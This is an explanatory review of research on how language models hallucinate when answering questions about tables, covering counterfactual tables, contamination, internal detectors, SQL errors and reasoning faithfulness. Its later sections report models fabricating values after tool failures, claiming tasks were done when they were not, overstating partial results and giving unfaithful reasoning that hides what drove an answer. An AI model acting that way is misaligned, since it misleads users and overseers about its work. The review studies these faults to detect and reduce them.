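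GPT-3.5 still answered 16.5% of questions correctly on WikiTableQuestions when only the cells needed for the answer were missing. The remaining cells probably helped it guess, for example by showing which names were possible answers, so a correct answer without the needed cells doesn't have to come from memory. Two smaller systems trained on table questions also answered a few questions about the financial tables correctly after the key cells were removed, and all of those answers were "2019".

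Changing a cell shows which source a model uses when it has both the table and its memory, which removing the table can't show. If Maricopa's area is changed from 9,224 square miles to 7,224, a model that answers 7,224 must have used the table, and one that answers 9,224 almost certainly used its memory. A model that answers 1,635, the area of Cook County in the row above, has read the wrong row.

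The new value has to be plausible, because a careful model should flag a county of 9 square miles, and it has to be consistent with the rest of the table. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), an early study that swapped values between tables, lists tables that contradict themselves as a difficulty in making such tests. Anyone can run the test on their own table by changing one cell and asking the question again, preferably several times.

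### Altered facts about footballers and athletes

Wang and Liu applied the test to a database of football transfers. They swapped facts that a model is likely to have memorized, such as the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs and the citizenship of players, and made small changes to heights and dates of birth. They did not change the records of transfers and matches. They then asked 214 questions in two versions, one for each database, and told the models to use only the tables supplied.

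The questions have three levels. At the first, the answer is in one row of one table. At the second, the model has to follow a link between tables, for example from a player to his country and then to a fact about that country. At the third, it must first work out which rows matter, such as the row for a player's latest transfer before some date. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the ten models, first on the original facts and then on the altered ones.

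| Model | One table | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 |

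The first four models could read a single cell correctly even when it contradicted what they had learned, but all six lost accuracy when they had to combine cells. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely on the table less as the reasoning gets longer, but their results only partly support this. Five of the six models lost fewer points on multi-step questions than on questions with linked tables. One reason may be that the multi-step questions depend on transfers and matches, which are the same in both databases. The weaker models also had fewer correct answers to lose.

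Memory probably caused much of the drop. Wang and Liu read the explanations that came with changed answers and found many that cited real-world facts instead of the table's. But they don't give a count, and they haven't yet asked the questions without the tables or checked whether the wrong answers match the original values. Some of the errors could therefore be ordinary confusion over an odd table. The names in each question also come from that question's database, so the two versions may not be equally hard.

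Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, took tables of athletes' medals from Wikipedia, altered some of the facts, and had models answer questions either by reading the tables or by writing SQL without seeing any values. When GPT-4o read the tables and reasoned in steps, it answered 69.9% of questions correctly on the original tables and 48.5% on the altered ones. When it wrote SQL, with examples chosen to suit each question, it scored 71.6% on the original tables and 68.7% on the altered ones. Altering the tables lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 10.7 points when it read them and by 0.2 points when it wrote SQL.

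The original set had 578 questions and the altered set had 699, so they were not matched pairs, and the altered set may have been harder. But harder questions should also have lowered scores on the SQL route, which fell only 3 points with GPT-4o. Memory therefore probably explains most of the 21-point drop in reading, unless the altered tables were harder only for a model that reads them. On the SQL route, the model never sees the cells, so it has little opportunity to replace their values with remembered ones.

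Experiments on ordinary text gave similar results. In *Task Matters* (2025), every model did worse when a passage contradicted what it had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge. Copying one cell requires almost no knowledge, which is consistent with the strong models' results on single tables.

A drop in accuracy on altered tables can combine two effects, because the model's memory no longer helps and also interferes. *MemoReason* (2026), which also works with text, instead replaces the real people, places and dates in a document with invented ones. The model can't answer a question about an invented space programme from memory, but nothing it remembers contradicts the document either. Running both tests on the same tables would show how large each effect is.

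### How reliable the memory is

Recall would do little harm on public data if models remembered everything correctly, and for famous figures they come fairly close. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about share prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023. The models averaged 85.4% accuracy on the price questions, but the score takes into account how precise each answer is, so it is not the share of prices they got exactly right.

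*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises similar work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that models often reproduced economic figures from before their training cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking information in the prompt nor telling the models to respect historical boundaries prevented this. Telling a model to use only the table may be just as ineffective.

Models may not remember less famous figures. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) blanked out the figures in claims based on statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Qwen3 restored the exact value in only 2% of cases.

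Models also recall facts less accurately when they have to produce many at once. In *RelationalFactQA*, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) asked models to write whole tables without any source. The results were nearly perfect for the names and states of American counties, but errors appeared when the researchers also requested areas. In one table, the model listed Maricopa County at 8,500 square miles. It gave the correct figure, 9,224, when asked about Maricopa alone, so it had learned the fact but failed to produce it in the longer table. In a similar test, accuracy on a single column fell steadily from 100% to 20% as the number of requested columns rose from one to fifty.

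The full benchmark has 696 questions, whose correct answers average 27 rows and 5 columns. None of the nine models tested, which included GPT-4.1, got more than 25% of the rows right. This measure is strict if one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong. In that case, a model that got 76% of cells right would get only about a quarter of five-column rows right, assuming its errors were independent. Its tables would still be unacceptable, because about one cell in four would be wrong and the wrong cells would look no different from the others.

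### Test tables that were in the training data

Memory can also distort benchmark scores. A model that saw a benchmark's tables or answers in training can earn points without reading the tables, a problem called contamination. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it affects WikiTableQuestions.

There is good evidence that language models memorise tables. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, 2024) reports that they had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word, and that they made better predictions on those datasets than on ones released after their training, though they still did reasonably well on the new ones. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviews five papers on prediction from tables and finds that none checked for contamination, although all used public datasets.

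The same review cites Silvestri and others, who found that performance fell to near-random levels when they removed or scrambled meaningful column names and categories. The review suggests that memorisation explains the apparent skill. The drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because a model can also use a column name such as "income" to interpret the numbers in a dataset it has never seen.

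Tests for word-for-word memory have the opposite weakness and can miss contamination. According to *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), they fail to detect it in smaller and open models. The paper proposes multiple-choice quizzes built from real rows and altered copies. It compares the model's results with those of simpler programs, so that a high score doesn't count as memory if the rest of the data makes the answer easy to guess.

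The same doubt applies to company reports. Panda acknowledges that a model checking financial statements may remember the company's figures, and that only tests on invented companies or on filings from after its training could show whether it does. This objection also applies to FAITH, because its 2024 filings were public before several of the tested models were released.

Wang (2026), in *GLEAN*, a different Wang from the author of the football study, looked for contamination in questions about tables. One of the tests takes a value mentioned in the question and replaces it with another value from the same column. On 1,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, this reduced the F1 of TAPEX, an older model built for tables, from 0.507 to 0.349. For TAPAS, another such model, F1 fell from 0.290 to 0.211. (F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.)

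Human reviewers found that the swaps usually changed the right answer, so these drops don't reliably show how much of the score came from memory. If answers are still scored against the old table, a model that reads the altered table correctly loses the point, while a model that repeats a memorised answer keeps it. A drop would then be evidence, if anything, that the model was reading the table. Wang therefore treats the swaps as a stress test and not as a clean measure of contamination.

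Rewording the questions with GPT-5.2 changed both models' scores on WikiTableQuestions by 0.003 or less, so neither seems to have depended on the exact wording. On TableBench, rewording cut TAPEX's score from 0.137 to 0.010, but the original score was so low that we can infer little about what TAPEX had memorised.

Wang also counted a wrong answer as a hallucination when the right answer was a cell in the table and the model's answer was not. Such errors made up 40.3% of all responses from the smaller version of TAPAS and 6.6% of TAPEX's, while TAPEX far more often gave the wrong cell. The same check would catch some remembered figures, because they may appear nowhere in the table. Memory is an unlikely explanation for TAPAS's errors, though, because TAPAS selects cells and, if necessary, calculates with them. Its answers from outside the table are more likely to be unnecessary sums or formatting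 problems.

It is therefore still unclear how much contamination inflates scores on table questions. GPT-3.5 scored 7% on WikiTableQuestions without the tables, which suggests that it couldn't simply recite the answers. Similarly, *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) found that models' scores on multiple-choice questions fell to nearly the level of random guessing when the tables were missing. But newer models may remember more, and a familiar table in the prompt may help a model recall an answer that it couldn't recall from the question alone.

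### Looking for the problem inside the model

Altering a table can show which source a model used, but the model has to answer again. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for signs inside the model as it answered. They suspected two faults. The model's attention may concentrate on the few facts that link the question directly to an answer and neglect the surrounding facts, or its internal representation of the answer may shift away from the supplied data and towards what it learned in training. Much of that knowledge is in the feed-forward layers, which process the information that attention has gathered.

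Their attention measure is called Structural Shortcut Reliance, or SSR. As a model writes each token of its answer, it divides its attention over the input in shares that add up to 1. Let *a*(key) be the share that goes to the key facts and *a*(rest) the share that goes to everything else. Then

SSR = average of [*a*(key) − *a*(rest)]

where the average covers every token of the answer, every layer and every attention head (the separate units that direct attention within a layer). If 0.7 of the attention goes to the key cells and 0.3 elsewhere, SSR is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The measure runs from −1 to 1. In the main experiment its median was 0.727, which means that about 86% of the attention went to the key facts.

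The grounding measure is the Semantic Alignment Score, or SAS. A model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and pieces with related content tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each answer token *t*, Li and colleagues take its vector *h*ₜ from a late layer and compare it with the vector *g*ᵢ of each relevant fact. They keep the best match and average over the *T* tokens:

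SAS = (1/*T*) × Σₜ maxᵢ cos(*h*ₜ, *g*ᵢ)

If an answer has two tokens whose best matches are 0.5 and 0.3, SAS is 0.4. For a question about the South's revenue in 2025, the key fact is the cell with 76. The relevant facts might also include the South's 2024 revenue and the other regions' 2025 revenue.

In the main experiment, Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, answered 5,000 questions about films. Each had an answer one step away in a knowledge graph, such as a film's release year, and the prompt included the fact needed. Li and colleagues also tested two-step graph questions and 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions. They divided the answers into four groups by whether each measure was above or below its median. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

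| Attention to key facts | Grounding | One-step graph | Two-step graph | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

In all three tests, the group with low attention to the key facts and high grounding had the fewest errors, and one of the low-grounding groups had the most. Li and colleagues conclude that grounding is the more consistent sign of error. On the graph questions, the differences between groups are notable, but across the 5,000 individual answers each measure was only weakly correlated with whether the answer was wrong (0.15 for grounding and 0.05 for attention, ignoring the sign).

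On tables, the groups hardly differ. The model was wrong at least 80.9% of the time in every group, so knowing an answer's group barely helps a reader decide whether to trust it. Li and colleagues also count any answer that matches the reference poorly as a hallucination, so the label covers miscounts and skipped rows as well as remembered figures.

### Why the detector isn't ready for tables

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the two measures. Its AUROC was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B, while the best of six other methods reached 0.69 and 0.50, respectively. All these scores come from one-step questions about films, the kind the classifier was trained on. Li and colleagues mention effective detection across structured formats in their abstract, but they report no detector score for tables.

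Neither measure is a good detector alone. Attention had an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama 2 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5, and grounding had 0.63 for both. Two weak signals can be strong together if their combination matters, and the four groups suggest that it does to some extent. Still, the jump to 0.83 is large enough that someone should repeat the test on different questions.

The detector is hard to use mainly because, like Yang and colleagues' first critic, it needs the correct answer, and anyone who had that could compare it with the model's. The detector uses the correct answer to identify the key facts, which in a graph lie on the shortest path from the question to that answer and in a table connect the question to the cell that contains it. Some correct answers, such as the East's 30% growth, are not in any cell.

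Using the correct answer may also make the detector look better than it is. The detector judges grounding against facts that include the correct answer, so a wrong answer may match them less well just because it is wrong. The paper's checks on the order and choice of facts concern the attention measure and don't rule this out. Some of the rival methods, such as those based on the model's own confidence, don't use the correct answer. A fairer test would select the key cells from the question alone.

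The results also don't show that memory caused the errors. Li and colleagues interpret low grounding as a return to what the model learned in training, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They didn't alter any facts to see whether the model would give the remembered value. Measuring SAS on the altered football database would be a good way to test this. The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the same pattern appeared in a further check on graph questions using Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion. Much larger models may behave differently.

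### Invented tables with no source

All of these checks compare an answer with a table. When a model invents the table, there may be nothing to compare it with. For example, a model can report results from an experiment that never took place, including method names, benchmarks and scores with decimal places.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for statistical traces of this in research papers about language processing. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on related topics. Three doctoral students in computer science tried to tell real tables from fake ones in a set of 50 and scored an AUROC of only 0.66.

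The idea behind the detector is that a model can imitate the labels of a results table more easily than its numbers. Huang and colleagues have a second language model read each table twice, once with the numbers hidden and once with only the digits. Each time they calculate perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If *d* is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the labels, then

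mismatch = sign(*d*) × ln(1 + |*d*|)

With perplexities of 15 for the digits and 8 for the labels, *d* is 7 and the mismatch is ln 8, or about 2.1. A high value means the numbers are unusual for a table whose labels look normal.

The detector also uses the table's shape and simple statistics of its numbers. On average, 42% of the columns in a fake table from GPT-4o rose or fell continuously from top to bottom, compared with 19% in a real one, and the fake tables repeated values more often. Real tables more often had a row in which one number was the difference between two others, as when a paper lists two scores and the improvement. However, wider tables have more chances for such a match, so this statistic may partly measure size.

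With all of these features, the detector's AUROC was 0.987 on GPT-4o's papers. Most of that performance could come from the shape of the tables, since features such as the number of rows and columns reached 0.963 by themselves. The mismatch, which Huang and colleagues present as the key feature, reached only 0.637 to 0.794, depending on which model did the reading. GPT-4o wrote its papers from a fixed template, so the detector may have learned to recognize that template's tables more than invented numbers.

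Its results on fake papers by another model, GPT-5.2, support this. AUROC fell to 0.883, and with the threshold set to flag about 5% of genuine papers, the share of fakes it caught fell from 93.3% to 21.8%. In a set of 1,000 papers with 10 fakes, the detector would catch about 2 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 53 genuine papers. It is also of little use for a single invented figure in an answer, such as the East's $9 million profit, because one number has no row or column to analyse.

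Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it should have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine, so the threshold doesn't carry over to these papers. The researchers rightly treat the 17 as candidates for a closer look, not as suspected frauds.

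## Answers computed by code that the model writes

When a program reads the table and does the arithmetic, a model has far fewer chances to miscopy a cell, skip a row or substitute a figure from memory. It's tempting to conclude that running code removes hallucination altogether. That argument needs four premises:

1. The computer runs the program exactly.
2. The program expresses the question that the user asked.
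3. The data are as the program assumes.
4. The model reports the program's output truthfully.

Computers run programs exactly, apart from rounding errors too small to matter here. The other three premises can all fail, often without an error message.

### Queries that run but answer a different question

Suppose a company keeps the revenue table in a database. The column `rev_2025` contains forecasts made before the year began (132 for the North, 100 for the South and 60 for the East), while `rev_2025_final` contains the actual revenue. Someone asks which region grew fastest, and the model writes this query:

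```
SELECT region,
       100.0 * (rev_2025 - rev_2024) / rev_2024 AS growth
FROM revenue
WHERE region <> 'Total'
ORDER BY growth DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query returns the South, with growth of 25%, but the South shrank by 5% and the right answer is still the East, with 30%. The query correctly leaves out the Total row and divides by the 2024 figure, and the database reports no error because `rev_2025` exists and contains numbers. The 25% is calculated from two real cells, so it isn't a fabrication, and a check that every figure comes from the data would pass it.

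*TAHOE* (2026) calls this a semantic error, as opposed to a syntax error, which makes the database reject the query. Its example of a semantic error is a query that ends in `LIMIT 1` and so returns one row when the user wanted ties included. The query above would also leave out ties. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) lists confusion between similarly named columns as one of its own system's semantic errors.

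Wrong filters seem to be more common than wrong columns. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorts 288 semantic errors by kind. Of these, 129 are wrong filters, which include or exclude the wrong rows, and 44 are wrong joins, which match up the wrong rows from different tables. Only 9 queries returned the wrong columns, although a wrong column can also make a filter or a join wrong. A human audit estimated that about 17.5% of the 508 questions had a suspect reference query, so a mismatch with the reference doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

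### Questions that need a prediction

Sometimes no column contains the answer. *TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 779 questions of this kind about 35 tables. (A different Ji wrote *PHANTOM*.) In one, a 51-year-old non-smoker gives his region, body mass index and number of children, and asks what medical insurance bill to expect. The table lists other people's bills but has no row for him. A model has to recognise that he wants a prediction, and then estimate his bill from the data on those people.

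The researchers tested nine models from 2025 or earlier, both reading the tables as text and running Python. Scores run from 0 to 1, but they aren't shares of correct answers, because predictions of amounts can earn partial credit for a close estimate and for a sensible range. Gemini 3 Flash did best at predicting a single outcome, scoring 0.66 when it used code. Qwen3-Instruct did worse with code (0.43) than without it (0.57), because it often filtered the table for matching rows or did simple arithmetic, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 trained a statistical model in over 60% of cases.

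Qwen3-Instruct could write the necessary code. Its score rose from 0.43 to 0.56 when the prompt named the column to predict, the type of task and the meaning of the other columns. Most of the loss from using code therefore came from the model misunderstanding the question.

A model that recognises the task may still predict badly. Ji and colleagues gave the target column and the person's details directly to a set of conventional prediction programs, which scored 0.76, ten points better than Gemini but well short of 1. Some of these outcomes are therefore probably hard to predict from the tables.

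A better method can give a less accurate answer, as in the insurance question, where the man's actual bill was $9,391. Without code, DeepSeek-V3.2 looked at similar people and estimated $9,630 to $10,000. In the example with code, the model trained a regression, a standard method for estimating amounts, and predicted $13,500 to $14,000, which is 44% to 49% too high. Ji and colleagues attribute errors like this to overly simple regressions that miss the combined effect of age and body mass index.

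### Looking for planted patterns

Other questions can be answered from the table, but only by someone who chooses the right analysis. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by planting patterns in six public datasets, each cut to 1,000 rows. The datasets cover topics such as house prices, bicycle rentals and road traffic.

One program edits a table to add a pattern, for example by raising bicycle rentals around a moderate temperature and lowering them on either side. A second program checks that the pattern is clear. In the bicycle example, it sorts the rows by temperature into five equal groups and requires that rentals rise to a single highest group, which must contain the planted peak, and then fall. A third program calculates the correct answer. A model can't answer from its memory of the public dataset, because the pattern wasn't in the original.

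Some questions ask what is wrong with the data, such as which category label really means "unknown". Others ask how the columns affect an outcome, such as which column has a peak and where. Each model answered 140 questions, made up of 70 problems in both statistical and business language, and could run Python on the table. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | All questions | Data quality | Effects of columns |
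|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0 | 85.5 | 51.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7 | 82.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7 | 77.6 | 18.8 |
| All six | 64.6 | 83.8 | 41.9 |

The data-quality scores look surprisingly good given how badly models with code handled the defective tables of RADAR. This may be because most of the data-quality questions specify what kind of defect to look for, whereas a user who asks for an average gives no such hint.

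The low scores on the effects of columns come largely from the choice of method. In one problem about road traffic, GPT-5.6 Luna had to find the two columns that reveal the strongest pattern when combined, which were month and temperature. It ranked pairs of columns partly by mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and chose month and weather description. With 28 weather descriptions and 12 months, there are 336 possible combinations for 1,000 rows, or about three rows each. In groups that small, chance alone can produce what looks like a strong pattern. Jia and colleagues suggest that this may explain the error. If they are right, the code correctly calculated a measure that was poorly suited to the question.

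The models also got more questions about the effects of columns right when the questions were worded in statistical language (51.0%) than in business language (32.8%). But some of the business questions are vague. Three planted patterns share the question "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?", so a model could find a pair that really is odd and still be marked wrong.

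Giving the language models summaries and fitted statistical models of each table raised their accuracy on the effects of columns from 41.9% to 68.0%, but barely changed their accuracy on data quality. The gain may be smaller on other tables, because the fitted models estimate the effects of single columns and of pairs, the same kinds of effects that the researchers had planted in these tables.

### Blank cells and missing rows

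A program can express the question perfectly and still give a wrong answer because of what is in the file. Suppose a column contains 40, a blank and 50, and the program calculates the average. The result is (40 + 50)/2 = 45 if it skips the blank, but (40 + 0 + 50)/3 = 30 if it counts the blank as zero.

The software's defaults often determine this choice without any warning. In pandas, the usual function for loading a CSV file marks the blank as missing, and the averaging function then skips it, which gives 45. SQL's `AVG` function also skips missing values. But the import command of SQLite, a widely used database program, stores an empty CSV field as empty text by default, and SQLite's `AVG` counts that text as zero, so the same file and question give 30. Neither program reports an error, and the right answer depends on what the blank means. Missing values are common, appearing in 47.3%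 of the tables that accompany TopBench's questions.

Programs also compute answers as if the rows they receive were the whole table. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as file readers and databases. In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows in a sales table, with no warning. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

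Incomplete results like this led to a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications. The term doesn't fit this one well, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received. The agent's error was to claim that this sum covered all the rows.

### Results reported after a tool or file has failed

Outright invention is possible when a tool returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, on requests for a single value from a fictional company system, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, and the tool always failed. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value anyway, without a warning, or declined for a made-up reason. Overall, 14.1% of the 688 responses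 in the main analysis were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses, % |
|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3 |
| Outdated information | 18.6 |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0 |
| An empty result | 8.1 |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5 |
| An error message (server error or timeout) | 0.0 |

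In every row but the last, the tool also returned a status of "ok". The model answered honestly every time the tool reported a failure, but was much less reliable when only the content showed the failure. The top figures may exaggerate the danger, because Sethi and colleagues also count a response as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", which a reader is unlikely to mistake for a real balance. The published rates don't separate these responses from invented amounts.

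Cut-off responses caused the fewest problems in the test by Sethi and colleagues but the most in the test by Kaynar and colleagues. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut off the value that the user wanted, so its absence was obvious, whereas half of a sales table looks like a complete smaller table.

The two studies also differ on error messages. In the test by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 11.1% of runs where the tool reported a missing file or other resource, and in 15.3% of runs where it denied permission. Their tasks had several steps and offered other ways to reach the answer, so some of these answers may come from failed workarounds rather than invention. Two of the four agents were also older Llama models. Across all faults, the rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%.

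AI companies have found the same behaviour in their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3, an earlier reasoning model, sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI measured how often responses misrepresented what the model had done or thought. With broken web-browsing tools, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, the rates were 47% and 17%. When OpenAI asked about charts but left out the images, which is much like asking about a file that never loaded, o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

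OpenAI attributes the problem to training, which can reward a model for fooling an imperfect grader. It gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't do them. This clearly helped but did not eliminate the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

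Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by changing the instructions. They required the model to begin its answer by marking retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and told it which results count as failures. But every tool call in their benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done perfectly. This method also needs testing on calls that succeed.

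Simply instructing the agents to be honest reduced errors less. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs. The rate didn't fall at all when the data was incomplete, presumably because the agents hadn't detected that anything was missing.

### What a reader can check, and who can do it

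The code behind an answer shows which column and rows the calculation used, what it divided by and whether it replaced blanks with zero. A written answer such as "South, 25%" doesn't show these choices, and a model's prose description of them may be wrong. Anyone with the code and the data can rerun the program and check whether it produces the reported number. This check can also catch a number that the model reported without running the program.

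A program can do some of this checking. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that compares the main figures in an agent's answer with everything its tools returned, and recalculates simple totals and averages. A stronger language model also checks for other problems, such as an answer to a different question. Together, the two kinds of check raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. They helped much less with incomplete data, where the share of wrong or unsupported answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the checks in code alone brought no improvement. The $32,000 would pass, because it matches the rows the agent received. Comparing the number of rows the program used with the number in the original file would catch the error.

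*SQLens* (2025) checks the query itself for warning signs. Some come from the database, such as a filter condition that no row meets, and others come from a language model that compares the query with the question. The forecast query has no filter condition that rules out every row, so a detector would have to find out what `rev_2025` means to catch the error.

Human reviewers have the same difficulty. A programmer can see that the query uses `rev_2025` but may not know that the column contains forecasts, while the finance manager who knows this may not read SQL. Many people ask language models about tables because they don't know a query language, so the users who depend most on the code often can't check it.

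Users can still check some things without reading code. The program can print the names of the columns it used, the number of rows and the number of blanks, which is safer than having the model describe them. Users can also run the program on a tiny file with a known answer. For example, a file containing 40, a blank and 50 would show how the program treats blanks.

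## Correct answers with faulty reasoning

When a model answers by writing a program, the computer runs the code, so the code shows how the number was calculated. A chain of thought, however, can contain false statements about the table, and it can misreport how the model reached its answer. Researchers call both faults "unfaithful", although detecting each one requires a different test.

A reasoning step has table support if the table's cells confirm it. Written reasoning has process faithfulness if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

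The earlier response incorrectly gave the North's 2025 revenue as 128 but still correctly named the East as the fastest-growing region. If the model did work from that figure, its reasoning accurately describes what it did, but the table doesn't support the step that uses 128.

Suppose the user had added, "I'm fairly sure it's the East." The model settles on the East because of this remark, then writes out the correct growth rates of all three regions without mentioning the remark. The table supports every step, but the model didn't reach its answer through them. Nobody could tell this from the response alone. It would take a second test, for example with a remark in favour of the North, to see whether the answer changes to match.

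### From a correct answer to sound reasoning

Anyone who grades only final answers assumes that a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often faulty reasoning also leads to correct answers. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 responses contain faulty reasoning, and the other 70 are all correct. If 10% of the faulty responses reach the correct answer, only 3 of the 73 correct answers (4%) rest on faulty reasoning. If 50% do, the share is 15 of 85 (18%). If 95% do, the share is 29%, close to the 30% among all responses, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that the reasoning was sound.

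Many errors, like the misread 128, don't affect the outcome. Occasionally an error produces the expected answer, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's inexact division did in the shopping centre example.

A model is much more likely to reach the correct answer by luck when the question is yes-or-no. If the question is whether the East grew faster than the North, a model that wrongly divides by the 2025 figures gets 23.1% and 13.0%, and still correctly answers yes. Nearly two thirds of Qwen3-8B's responses with a table-value error on SciTab's true-or-false claims still gave the correct final answer.

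A model may also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, because it remembers the fact or because the user suggested the answer. *Causality Meets the Table* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often answer table questions by relying on which words occurred together in their training text, instead of by reasoning. If such a shortcut gives the right answer, mistakes in the steps written afterwards won't change it.

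Correct answers can also rest on mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on logic problems, rewarding only its final answers, and then used a theorem prover to check the statements in 1,768 correct responses. Of about 89,000 statements, 94.6% followed from the facts of the problem. The responses had about 50 statements each on average, of which nearly three didn't follow. At most 10.6% of the responses failed a stricter test of whether the reasoning supported the final answer, and some of those made valid arguments that the test couldn't recognise.

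### Inserting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested process faithfulness by inserting a bad argument into a model's reasoning and observing how the model responded. If the written reasoning drives the answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer, or the model should explain why the answer stays the same.

For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw, such as a miscalculation or a misreading, that led to a specific wrong answer. For the revenue question, the argument might be "The North added $18 million, more than any other region, so the North grew fastest." GPT-5 screened the arguments and human reviewers checked a sample, which left 7,186 items in seven subjects. Each tested model first answered normally. Then the researchers placed the flawed argument at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and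 let the model continue.

They counted the model as faithful on an item if it met two conditions:

- **Consistency.** In both runs, the reasoning and the answer take the same position, or the model explicitly says what was wrong with the earlier position before leaving it.
- **Influence.** The inserted argument changes the position of the model's own reasoning or of its answer.

They excluded items where the inserted argument agreed with what the model had concluded by itself.

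A model fails on consistency if its reasoning continues to support the North but it then answers "East" without mentioning the change. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is faulty because it supports a different answer.

The table task consists of 939 claims from SciTab. These are the percentages of faithful results for eight of the twelve models, all with openly available weights:

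| Model | Table claims | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8 | 73.3 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.5 | 64.2 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | 73.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 42.0 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.5 | 61.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| All twelve models | 57.9 | 50.3 |

Models did better on tables than on mathematics (28.1%) or writing code (24.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model must correct any error to finish a calculation or a program, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas it can argue either side of a claim.

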